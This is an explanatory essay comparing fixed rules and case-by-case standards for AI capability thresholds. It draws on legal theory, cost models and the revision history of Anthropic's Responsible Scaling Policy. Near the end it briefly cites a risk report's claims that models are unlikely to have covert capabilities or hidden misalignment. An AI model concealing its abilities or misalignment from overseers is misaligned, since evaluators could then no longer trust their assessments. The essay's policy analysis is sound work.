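# Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment in setting AI capability thresholds

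## What makes a threshold a rule or a standard

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model becomes subject to an extra duty or restriction, such as tighter security, a delayed release or a halt to training. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models, publish these thresholds in policies called frontier safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework typically pairs a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, with the safeguards the company promises to have in place once a model has that ability. Developers test for these abilities with capability evaluations, in which a model tries to solve virology problems, attack a practice computer network or finish a piece of AI research without help.

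Governments have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations). In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it.

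Anyone setting a capability threshold has to decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave until there is a particular model to assess. Lawyers have written extensively about this choice in terms of rules and standards.

### Before the case or during it

A rule is a norm that sets its test before any case arises, so applying it means checking a few facts. A standard is a norm in general terms, such as "reasonable", "adequate" or "significant", and whoever applies it decides what those terms require in each case. The usual example is the speed limit, which Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, contrasts with a law against driving faster than is reasonable. Under a limit of 65 miles per hour, a driver breaks the law at 66 but not at 65, regardless of road conditions. Under the reasonableness law, someone has to consider the traffic and weather and decide what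 speed was sensible.

Rules and standards differ in whether the law's content is set before or after people act. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) bases its comparison of the two forms' costs on this difference, which it separates from how simple or complex a law is. A tax code, for example, can run to thousands of pages and consist almost entirely of rules.

Two US Supreme Court cases about railroad crossings show the same court taking each side. Bodansky (2003), in *Rules and Standards in International Law*, calls the pair a common illustration of the distinction. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the driver was Nathan Goodman, who was taking a truck over a crossing he knew, in daylight, when a train doing at least sixty miles an hour killed him. His widow argued that a railway building had blocked his view until he was about twenty feet from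 the first rail, and a jury found for her. The Court reversed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle. Juries usually decide what due care requires, Holmes conceded, but a clear standard of conduct "should be laid down once for all by the Courts". (Holmes's word is "standard". In the later vocabulary, what he laid down is a rule.)

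Seven years later the U.S. Supreme Court reconsidered that sentence in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped at a crossing where parked box cars hid the main line. He looked, listened, heard neither bell nor whistle, and drove on, and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts relied on *Goodman* to reject his claim because he had not got out to look. Justice Benjamin Cardozo considered what getting out would have involved. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so it could reach the crossing by the time a driver who had walked forward to look was back in his seat and moving. Pokora also had no good place to leave the truck. On the side track the box cars might roll into it, and if he left it at the curb, whatever he had seen would be useless by the time he had walked back.

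Cardozo agreed that Goodman himself deserved to lose, since he had a clear view of the train for eighteen feet. But Cardozo limited the duty to get out and sent Pokora's case to a jury to decide what reasonable caution required at that crossing on that day. He also gave a more general reason that bears on any new technology. He thought courts should base fixed tests of prudent conduct on everyday experience, and take the most care in framing them where there is "no background of experience" to draw on.

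### Rules that miss their purpose

A rule is overinclusive when it catches harmless cases and underinclusive when it misses harmful ones. Holmes's duty was overinclusive at Pokora's crossing, because it put a driver at fault who may have been as careful as anyone could be. It was also underinclusive, because a driver could obey it by getting out and glancing along the track, then climb back in and dawdle across.

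The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) gives the fullest account of why this happens, and his *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) summarises it. Every rule is a generalisation with some justification behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. Such mismatches come with generalising. DeCew, reviewing the book, notes that for Schauer a mismatch does not make a rule defective, and only raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule when a counterexample appears.

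When a rule fits a case badly, a decision-maker has two options. She can treat the rule as transparent and do whatever serves its purpose. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making, and under it rules are only rules of thumb. Or she can treat the rule as entrenched and follow it even where it gives the wrong answer. On Schauer's account, only the second is decision by rule. Whether a sentence is a rule depends more on how the people who apply it treat it than on its wording, so one cannot tell from the text of a policy whether its thresholds are rules.

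Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and turning away a bear widens it. Narrowing seems the smaller assertion of power, at least when the decision-maker is a police officer or a judge, though Schauer warns that this depends on whose mistakes one fears more. The comparison looks different when an AI company applies its own policy, because a company that says its model is over the threshold but the threshold doesn't really fit it is exempting itself.

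Compute thresholds can be both overinclusive and underinclusive. A large model may be harmless, and a smaller one may be dangerous, especially as better algorithms get more ability out of each operation. Drafts of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried to address each problem. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which guarded against underinclusion. The final version dropped that alternative and instead required more than 10^26 FLOP *and* a training cost above $100 million, which guarded against overinclusion. As *Legal Considerations* observes, the cost floor changed nothing in the short run, because any model of that size already cost more than $100 million to train. It would have begun to matter as computing got cheaper.

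### Certainty, fairness, responsibility and power

Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, credits rules with two distinct virtues. They give people the certainty to plan, and they restrain officials, who under a loose norm can decide on grounds they would not admit to, from corruption to political bias. But rules are arbitrary in a different way. If the law sets adulthood at twenty-one because immature people lack judgment, officials must treat some mature twenty-year-olds as incompetent. A fixed line also lets the proverbial "bad man" walk right up to it, while a vague one might make him keep his distance. Kennedy gives the familiar replies that vagueness also deters good conduct, and that an uncertain penalty may deter less than a mild but certain one. He also argues that clear general rules can widen the gap between parties with lawyers and parties without,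 and AI developers are firmly in the first group.

Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, was sceptical of the whole debate because the stock arguments come in matched pairs and each side always has a reply. His formula for a legal directive is more useful here. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, quotes it as "if this, then that", with a "trigger" that identifies some event and a "response" that follows from it. One part can be fixed while the other requires judgment. Holmes's duty is the textbook example of a rule, and its response is fixed, since the driver must stop and get out. But its trigger is that the driver "cannot be sure otherwise", which somebody has to judge.

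Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, reviewed a Supreme Court term in which the Justices disagreed about the form of the law as well as its results. She finds fairness arguments for both forms. A rule makes officials treat like cases alike, while a standard lets them recognize important differences between cases that look alike under the rule. A judge applying a rule can also say that it left her no choice, so the blame for a bad result goes to whoever wrote it, whereas a judge applying a standard is responsible for her decision. Shiffrin (2010) extends this idea from judges to citizens and argues that the opacity of standards is often a virtue because people must work out for themselves what they owe to others. That is attractive when a company has promised "adequate" security and must think hard about what adequate means, but less so if the company would rather reach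 a particular answer.

### A scale with stops along it

Few real norms are pure rules or pure standards, and Korobkin describes how they shift between the two. A speed limit that judges occasionally waive for a dash to hospital is still a rule, though a less pure one. If they waive it often and unpredictably, it has become a standard, even though the posted limit hasn't changed. Standards can also become more like rules. If the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and one court holds that a flat without heating fails, the standard contains a rule once later courts treat that ruling as binding.

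Lists of factors fall between rules and standards. They name the facts that count but leave their weights open, so Korobkin places them closer to standards. Presumptions are closer to rules, because a fixed fact settles the matter unless the affected party proves otherwise. The AI Act uses both on the same question. It presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, though the developer may try to rebut this. The European Commission can still designate a model below that line after considering seven criteria, including the size of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. Crossing the compute line is therefore sufficient unless the developer rebuts the presumption, but it is not necessary. In the American executive order's interim definition, crossing the line was both necessary and sufficient for general-purpose models.

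Clermont objects that "rule" and "standard" are vague, since nobody agrees where on the scale one stops and the other starts. He proposes asking instead whether a norm is a checklist of yes-or-no conditions or calls for placing something on a scale of degree. This test is clearer and useful for examining a single clause, but a yes-or-no question can still require broad judgment ("is the model safe?"), and for thresholds it matters most when the question is answered. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the same idea of a spectrum to frontier AI, from a demand that systems be "safe and secure" to a demand that developers evaluate models under a named protocol. They add that the right point can differ between requirements within a single regime.

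### Three layers

A single threshold can also be a rule in one part and a standard in another. An AI threshold has three parts: the line, the evidence that a model has crossed it, and the consequence. Schlag's trigger and response cover the line and the consequence. Evidence is a separate part because a model's abilities can't be measured as directly as a car's speed, and much of the argument is over what would count as proof.

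Courts have faced the same problem. A police search usually needs probable cause, which is a standard, and the Supreme Court has refused to let lower courts turn proof of probable cause into what it called a "strict evidentiary checklist". *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) collects cases in which the Court insisted that lower courts apply a standard without turning it into rules.

Take a threshold that a model crosses if it "could compress two years of AI progress into one", a kind of line that developers have used for automated AI research. Each layer can go either way:

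| Layer | As a rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Line | The model doubles the yearly gain on a named index, measured against a named base period | The model "could compress two years of AI progress into one" |
| Evidence | A model that finishes fewer than five of ten listed research projects is below the line | The company weighs test results, staff reports and its own pace of research |
| Consequence | No release until an outside team has confirmed a listed set of security controls | The company adopts safeguards in proportion to the risk |

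The quoted wording contains two numbers but is still a standard, because whoever applies it has to interpret it after the model is finished. They must decide what kind of progress counts (test scores, efficiency or useful products, for example), which years set the normal pace, and whether "could" refers to the model alone or to the model with a thousand engineers and unlimited computing power.

The evidence rule in the table is one-sided, as such rules often are. A model that finishes three of the projects is below the threshold, a finding called a rule-out. A model that finishes six may or may not have crossed it, because the result is inconclusive. Unless the policy says what happens next, someone has to use judgment to decide. A judgment that considers all the evidence together is called a holistic determination.

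The layers also interact. A strict consequence attached to a loosely defined line may bind less than it seems to, because anyone who dislikes the consequence can find that the model has not reached the line. People tend to use discretion in whichever layer leaves the most room for it. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a company's threshold is a "bright line" without saying which layer the question is about.

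### Two other choices

A threshold is a rule if two people with the same facts and opposite interests would have to give the same answer when applying it. Otherwise it is a standard. People often assume that a number makes a rule and a phrase makes a standard, but the two-years-into-one line contains numbers and still requires judgment. So does SB 1047's $100 million floor, since the figure was to be the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer". "No dogs allowed" contains no number, yet a doorman can apply it without reflection. Kennedy notes that lawyers disagree, and change their minds over time, about which words are factual enough to work like this.

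The choice between voluntary and legal norms is also separate. A company can bind itself to a mechanical test that no law requires, and a statute can require only reasonable care. Executive Order 14110 contained both a standard, its broad description of models that pose serious risks to security, and a rule, the compute figure that applied until the Commerce Department could write something better. The two choices are still connected, because if a rule exists only while the people applying it follow it even where it fits badly, it matters a lot who can change it. A legislature has to pass an amendment in public, usually after the awkward case is over. A company can rewrite its own policy the same week it finishes a model that the test fits badly. A fixed test that its author will revise whenever it is inconvenient is, in Schauer's terms, a rule of thumb.

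## When to settle the content of a line

Even when whoever sets a threshold fully intends to stick to it, someone has to work out how much help with a biological weapon is too much and how to measure that help. Economists who study law have mostly asked whether it costs less to do this work before a case arises or during it. Their answer depends a good deal on how often such cases will come up.

### Paying once or paying every time

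Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, proposed that a legislature should decide how precise to make a law by comparing total costs. They expected precise rules where conduct varies little between cases, and noted that lawmakers must revise their rules more often in a changing environment. Kaplow (1992) developed the idea in more detail by examining who has to spend money on a law and when.

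Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work to predict and apply. To set a speed limit well, officials have to study the road, the traffic and the accident record, but they can write "drive at a reasonable speed" without studying anything. Drivers who want to know what the law requires before they act can read a speed limit off a sign, but under the reasonableness law they have to guess what a judge would later think. The official who applies that law to what happened then has to do the research that was skipped when it was written.

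Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a law requires when they can easily find out beforehand what that is, as they usually can with a rule. A developer planning a training run can compare the planned compute with the AI Act's line of 10^25 FLOP and budget for the duties that follow. Under a law against "unreasonable risk", the same developer would have to guess what the law requires, or pay lawyers for their best guess.

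Kaplow separates the timing of a norm's content from its complexity, which bears on the complaint that rules catch the wrong cases. A compute line is crude because it depends on one fact. Its drafter could add others, such as the kind of training data or the score on a named test, and it would still be a rule, though it would take more work to write. A standard can be just as crude if the official applying it considers only compute. Anyone who compares a one-line rule with a careful, well-researched judgment is comparing norms that differ in complexity as well as timing.

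The cost comparison fits on one line:

total cost = writing cost + n × (application cost + expected error loss)

Here n is the number of decisions. The application cost includes what the developer spends working out its position and what an official spends checking it. The expected error loss is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm it would do.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers in arbitrary units, suppose a rule takes 1,000 units to write. Each decision then adds 4 to apply the rule and 5 in expected errors, for a total of 9. A standard takes 100 units to write, and each decision adds 40 to apply it and 3 in expected errors, for a total of 43. The rule has the larger error loss because it will sometimes fit a case badly.

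| Number of decisions | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,090 | 530 |
| 26 | 1,234 | 1,218 |
| 27 | 1,243 | 1,261 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 4,400 |

The standard costs 900 less than the rule at the start but 34 more per decision, so it is cheaper overall for up to 26 decisions, and the rule is cheaper for 27 or more.

### Rules that wear out

The costs in the table are for a rule that never has to be rewritten. If its author has to rewrite it at full cost every 20 decisions, each version costs 1,180 to write and use, while the standard costs 860 for the same 20 decisions. After 100 decisions the rule has cost 5,900 and the standard 4,400, and the gap keeps growing. At these costs, a rule has to last about 30 decisions to be as cheap as the standard.

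That result depends heavily on assuming that a rewrite costs as much as the first draft. If each revision costs 500, the rule has the lower total cost after 60 decisions, at 2,540 against 2,680. Which case is closer to AI thresholds probably depends on what has gone out of date. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one of the same kind is a modest job, but if the test measured the wrong ability, the work has to start again.

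Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* gives a formal model of how laws become outdated. Lawmakers in the model choose how specific to make a law so as to maximise N × V − F − N × C, where N is how often the law applies, V is its value on each occasion, F is the cost of writing it and C is the cost of applying it once. More detail raises V and F and lowers C. Faster change in the world lowers both V and the gain from adding further detail. The best level of detail therefore rises with the frequency of use and falls with the rate of change. When both increase together, as in what Fon and Parisi call a "booming area of the law", the best level of detail could rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. Frontier AI is a clear example of such an area.

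Two of their other results are more useful here. Laws that are hard to amend should be less detailed, and laws that specialists apply should be more detailed. On cost grounds alone, a company should have the detailed thresholds, because it can amend its policy in a week and has its own experts to apply it, and a legislature should have the general ones. Governments' compute thresholds go against this advice. In the model, however, easy amendment only lowers costs, when in practice it also weakens a company's rule.

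Fon and Parisi illustrate the model with civil codes, using the number of provisions to measure detail. The French code of 1804 has 387 provisions on contracts and sales but only 5 on torts, the law of wrongful injury. They attribute this to the industrial revolution, which made older lists of specific wrongs obsolete. The German code of 1900 has 30 tort provisions, and the 2004 drafts of a European and an Israeli code have 62 and 54. The pattern fits the model loosely. Contract provisions fell from 387 in the French code to 273 in the German one, but the explanation there is the need to merge diverse local traditions. Fon and Parisi call the evidence anecdotal, and with five codes and a separate reason for the exceptions, the counts illustrate the model more than they test it.

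### How often the question comes up

The cost model needs a value for n, which for AI thresholds has to be a rough guess. Suppose that eight developers each finish four frontier models a year and check each one against thresholds for biology, cyberattack and AI research. That makes 12 findings a year for each company and 96 for the industry. Some company policies also call for repeat tests at set intervals, which would raise the number. Most of the findings would be easy, because a small or cheap model is usually nowhere near the most serious level. Perhaps one a year at each company, or eight in all, would be a close call about that level.

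People ask far more often whether a law covers a model at all. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model, or substantially modifies one, may have to ask this, including universities and small firms with no interest in the frontier. If they ask it a thousand times a year, the rule in the example costs 10,000 and the standard 43,100. A fixed compute line lets nearly all of them answer in a minute, which is a good reason to set the outer boundary of a law by rule even if everything inside it is left to judgment.

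Under the model, standards seem better for the rare, serious decisions. A company making 12 findings a year would not reach its 27th until the third year, and by then its test would probably need replacing. With only eight close calls a year across the industry, a detailed rule for them hardly seems worth writing.

But the companies are all asking much the same question. If each writes its own rule, the industry pays the writing cost eight times. If they share one, that cost is spread over about 100 findings a year, and the rule costs 1,900, compared with 4,400 for a shared standard. A company considering only its own policy would choose a standard, even though the companies together would do better with a common rule. The saving depends on someone writing the common rule, presumably a government or an industry body, and on one test fitting different developers' models reasonably well. Biology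 questions could probably meet the second condition, but a threshold for automated AI research might not, because it depends on how each company's research works.

### Precedents

Precedents gradually make a standard more like a rule, and they also make it cheaper to use. Suppose the first ten decisions under the standard cost 43 each, and precedents then bring the cost of each later decision down to 15. The rule now becomes cheaper overall only from the 104th decision instead of the 27th. Starting with a standard and building up its content case by case therefore postpones most of the cost of writing a rule until there are real cases to base it on.

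In court this happens more or less automatically, unless a higher court forbids it. Coenen is wary of such prohibitions because they keep lower courts from helping to develop the law, which deprives the Supreme Court of material for refining its own standards. AI companies have no equivalent system. One company's finding helps another only if the other can read the reasoning, and neither company has to follow it.

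Precedents can also mislead when each case differs slightly from the last in the same direction. Suppose a company finds a model below its threshold, then finds the next one below it too because it is only a little more capable. Each decision may seem reasonable, but after six of them the company may have a model well over the threshold without ever having felt that it was crossing it. A court comparing two car accidents has this problem less, if at all, because drivers' recklessness does not rise steadily from one case to the next. A company can guard against the problem by comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one, which in effect adds a small rule to the standard.

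### Unequal losses

The frequency argument works best when each mistake costs about as much as the paperwork. For a threshold about biological weapons, a single mistake could outweigh the cost of all the drafting and testing. If the error losses in the example are multiplied by 100, the rule costs 504 per decision and the standard 340, so the standard is cheaper for any number of decisions. This result depends on the example giving the standard the smaller error loss. If the standard's expected error loss were 6 instead of 3 before the multiplication, it would cost 640 per decision, and the rule would be cheaper from the seventh decision on.

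When the stakes are this high, the choice between a rule and a standard should depend on which leads to fewer serious mistakes, so the rarity of top-tier decisions is a poor reason to use a standard. The case for a standard has to be that a person weighing all the evidence will be right more often than a test fixed a year earlier. Mistakes also differ in severity, which an average error rate doesn't show. Adding security to a harmless model wastes money, while releasing a dangerous one without it may do irreversible damage. Someone writing a rule can therefore deliberately set the threshold low and accept more false alarms.

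### Facts that arrive late

A separate argument for standards would apply even if writing and applying laws cost nothing. The person who decides later may simply know more.

Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, safeguards cost 10 per model, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100. A rule that requires safeguards on every model costs 10 per model. If a developer instead spends 3 on testing each model and protects only the dangerous ones, the cost falls to an average of 5, assuming the test is always right. The saving comes entirely from knowing whether a particular model is dangerous, a fact that did not exist when the author wrote the rule. If the test misses more than about 28 per cent of the dangerous models, protecting every model is cheaper.

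Late information is also useful only if there is still time to act on it. A developer that learns in March that its model needs much stronger protection against theft cannot install that protection by April if the work takes a year. Someone therefore has to decide about the safeguards before the evidence about the model is in, because waiting would mean not having them in time if they turn out to be needed.

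Rules do better when the relevant facts are available beforehand, as they are for some parts of a threshold. Security engineers know, without seeing a particular model, that giving fewer people access to its weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) means fewer ways to steal them. It is much harder to know in advance what a model could do for a would-be poisoner. On this argument, the consequence of crossing a threshold is a better candidate for a rule than the evidence that a model has crossed it, which is a reason to treat the layers of a threshold separately instead of choosing one form for the whole.

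Another problem with the claim that later decision-makers know more is that the developer holds most of the new facts. Its staff run the tests, see the failures, know how much effort went into drawing out the model's abilities, and have used the model in their own work for weeks. A regulator or judge applying a standard to the same model learns what the developer passes on. Kaplow's comparison assumes that compliance costs are public information. Where they are private, a standard lets the better-informed party act strategically, for instance by presenting a cheap safeguard as impossibly expensive. Under a rule, that party has less to gain from distorting the facts, since applying the rule requires fewer of them.

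This is probably much of the reason that measures outsiders can check, such as compute, appeal to legislators. Letting developers apply the standard themselves would make use of their better information, but it would leave the decision with the party that has a financial stake in the answer.

### Waiting before legislating

A legislature can also put off the whole choice. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares passing a law to investing in a productive asset. The lawmaker cannot recover the cost if the law turns out badly, does not know how large the benefits will be, and can postpone the decision. Investors in that position often do better by waiting, even when the investment looks worthwhile today, because they can then avoid the bad outcomes.

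Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write. If the technology stays roughly as it is, the rule will bring benefits of 2,400, including 400 in the first year. If the technology shifts, the rule will bring only 200. The two outcomes are equally likely, so legislating now has an expected gain of 300. A legislature that waited a year to see whether the technology shifted would write the rule only if it hadn't. It would lose the first year's 400 but still gain 1,000 half the time, for an expected gain of 500, so waiting is better. If the first year accounted for 1,000 of the 2,400, though, the expected gain from waiting would be only 200, and the legislature should act at once.

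For AI, people are likely to disagree about the value of the first year. Someone who thinks that a model could help cause a catastrophe within a year will value it very highly, and a catastrophe is at least as irreversible as the cost of drafting a statute. Parisi and colleagues also extend their model to cases where lawmakers learn from having the law in force. That seems right for reporting duties, because a government that requires developers to report their large training runs learns how many there are and what the companies test for, which it could not see from outside. Another extension covers political time preference, the possibility that politicians weigh near and distant benefits differently from the public.

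A legislature can pass a vague law now and make it precise later, rather than either waiting or settling the details at once. For this reason, *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) treats the precision of a law as a degree of flexibility. Schuett and colleagues recommend a version of this approach for frontier AI. Policymakers would start mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, build up the government's own expertise, and move towards rules over time. The plan assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Because of that mismatch, close oversight is essential, and a country that adopted the principles without it would lack the main thing that makes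 them safe to use.

President Biden's executive order set an interim compute threshold up front. A good rule takes more work to write than a standard, but a crude number takes very little. Such a number may still be preferable to a vague phrase for a year or two if developers who cross it only have to file a report.

### If prediction becomes cheap

All of this assumes that working out the right answer takes a lot of work. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect that to change. They imagine lawmakers setting a broad goal and machines translating it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, that covers every possible situation. Instead of a posted speed limit or a duty to drive reasonably, a driver would get an instruction suited to that road at that moment. For AI developers, a similar system might take in a model's test results, training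 history and intended users, and return a list of required safeguards. In the cost formula, writing and application costs would both fall close to zero, which would remove the reason to choose between rules and standards.

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computation should make standards more attractive. The main drawback of a standard is that people cannot tell how it will apply, and better legal search and prediction reduce that drawback. Casey and Niblett start from similar premises but conclude that rules and standards will merge. Either change depends on the predictions being accurate.

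Fagan and Levmore (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, object that machine learning is less impressive when the past is unlike the future. That objection is especially strong for capability thresholds. Machine learning can draw on millions of recorded car journeys and many accidents. There are far fewer frontier models, each new one can do things its predecessors could not, and there are almost no recorded cases of the catastrophes that the thresholds exist to prevent. If the writing and application costs disappeared, only the expected error loss would remain in the formula, and that is the part machine prediction would reduce least in this field.

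Automated commands would also leave open who chooses the goal. A system can only turn "keep the risk of mass casualties low" into safeguards once somebody has decided how low, and that again means choosing between fixing a figure and leaving it to judgment. Endicott and Yeung (2021) raise a more basic objection to personalised micro-directives. They think some of the benefits are worth having, but that unrestrained use of such systems is incompatible with the rule of law, which requires both individuals and the state to keep their agency. The concern for individuals probably matters less when the commands go to a large company. The concern for the state still applies in full, since a government that let a predictive system decide which models were too dangerous to release would have handed over one of the decisions that citizens most need it to answer for.

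## How frontier safety frameworks moved from fixed tests to holistic determinations

Frontier AI companies have been choosing publicly between rules and standards since 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks. Both have since revised their frameworks, mostly by replacing fixed tests with judgment about the evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. They changed the thresholds themselves, and the consequences of crossing them, less consistently. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so their wording matters outside the companies too.

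### Anthropic's first policy and its four breaches

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how exact the testing rules were. The company specified its tests in advance for the Board to approve. Staff had to use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, and repeat the full assessment every three months. The tests also had to leave a "6x buffer", so that a model could be about six times further along in scaling and still fall short of the threshold. One threshold was autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running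 without human help, and reaching it automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

This was close to a pure rule about evidence, because employees who disagreed about how dangerous a model was would still have to agree on whether three months had passed.

In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy. In its running log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four places where it fell short:

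- Staff finished the latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, having used the time to improve elicitation.
- They replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks in the policy with others that they thought better matched its benchmark of work taking an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the text, they should have amended the policy first.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (sampling many answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to reason step by step).
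- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the 6x buffer, because no available technique could predict it with confidence.

Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance.

Only some of the items on the list support the call for flexibility. The late tests and substituted tasks are an ordinary consequence of fixed rules, since staff broke the policy's wording to do what they thought was a better job. The buffer is a stronger argument against the old text, which required a number that nobody knew how to produce. But the weak elicitation has nothing to do with rigidity, and the remedy for it is better tracking. A badly prompted model scores lower than it should and so looks safer than it is, which would be a failure under a sensible case-by-case standard as much as under a fixed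 rule.

The company also made the "minimal risk" judgment itself. Still, Anthropic could compile the list only because the text was exact. If the text had set no date and required only an informal forecast, Anthropic could not have found that staff were three days late or had missed a buffer.

### From tests to an affirmative case

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024, required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of running a prespecified set of tests. Anthropic said that predefined tests might miss emerging risks, or might be too conservative and flag models below the level that was really worrying. It also said that its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the Board to approve them in advance. Anthropic had just spent a year working under a fixed rule,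 and this second reason is an example of how such rules become outdated.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail. Staff had to do four things:

1. Map the most likely and most serious ways someone could misuse the model, and argue convincingly that they had left out no substantial risk.
2. Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score came from the model and not from a flaw in the test.
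3. Show that researchers with resources like a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results out of it, even with its safety training removed.
4. Forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round.

They put all this into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the case was good enough.

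The test was open-ended, but if staff could not make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards. In this respect the new text was stricter than a fixed list, since a model can pass an out-of-date list without anyone having shown that it is safe. Its weak point was that the two executives had to find the model "sufficiently below" the threshold, and the text gave no figure for how far that was.

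Anthropic's rules about when to test kept some numerical triggers. A model needed a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other techniques. If a model had reached neither trigger, it needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. Applying the fourfold trigger still required judgment, because Anthropic described how to measure Effective Compute as an open research question. Anthropic set the other trigger in calendar months because it had no measure of how much the improvements increased capability.

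The old buffer would have worked well with this schedule, because a model that passed would be at least a factor of six below the threshold and so would still be below it at the next test, after a fourfold increase. Once the buffer became an informal forecast, whether the next test would come in time depended on how accurate the forecast was.

Version 2.0 also turned the autonomous-replication threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would now prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically change the safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for the stronger safeguards. The company had found its rule overinclusive and, because it had written the rule itself, could change it.

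Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still had a checkpoint that served partly as a fixed rule. Staff could rule out both of the policy's AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not yet perform a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. This test is easy to apply and its result is hard to dispute, but only while models fail it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the lower threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

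The safeguards also loosened. Version 1.0 specified measures for the third safety level, while version 2.0 described the outcome that security and deployment controls had to achieve. The later version kept one figure, an expectation that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat tiers. That May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third-level security had to stop. These were employees who had standing access to a model's weights or could request it.

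When Anthropic dropped preapproved tests, it lost a safeguard against bias. If the Board approves a test before the model is scored, neither the Board nor the company can shape the test to suit the result. Under an affirmative case, the staff who choose and interpret the tests may already have been using the model for weeks. Version 2.2 did include some protection, such as feedback from internal and external experts, but that feedback generally served to improve future methods. Anthropic expected to collect it before a decision only when the issue was high-stakes.

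### "A strong argument"

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own, which ended its earlier promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic kept the safety levels as labels for its existing safeguards, but wrote that listing specific controls for future models had proved "overly rigid".

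It also admitted that this approach is difficult because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Its preferred solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, since developers would otherwise judge their own.

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some idea of how an argument can replace a score. The section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Critics can dispute any of these claims, which is an advantage over a bare pass mark. But they can't show that the company failed the test as conclusively as they could show that it missed a deadline by three days.

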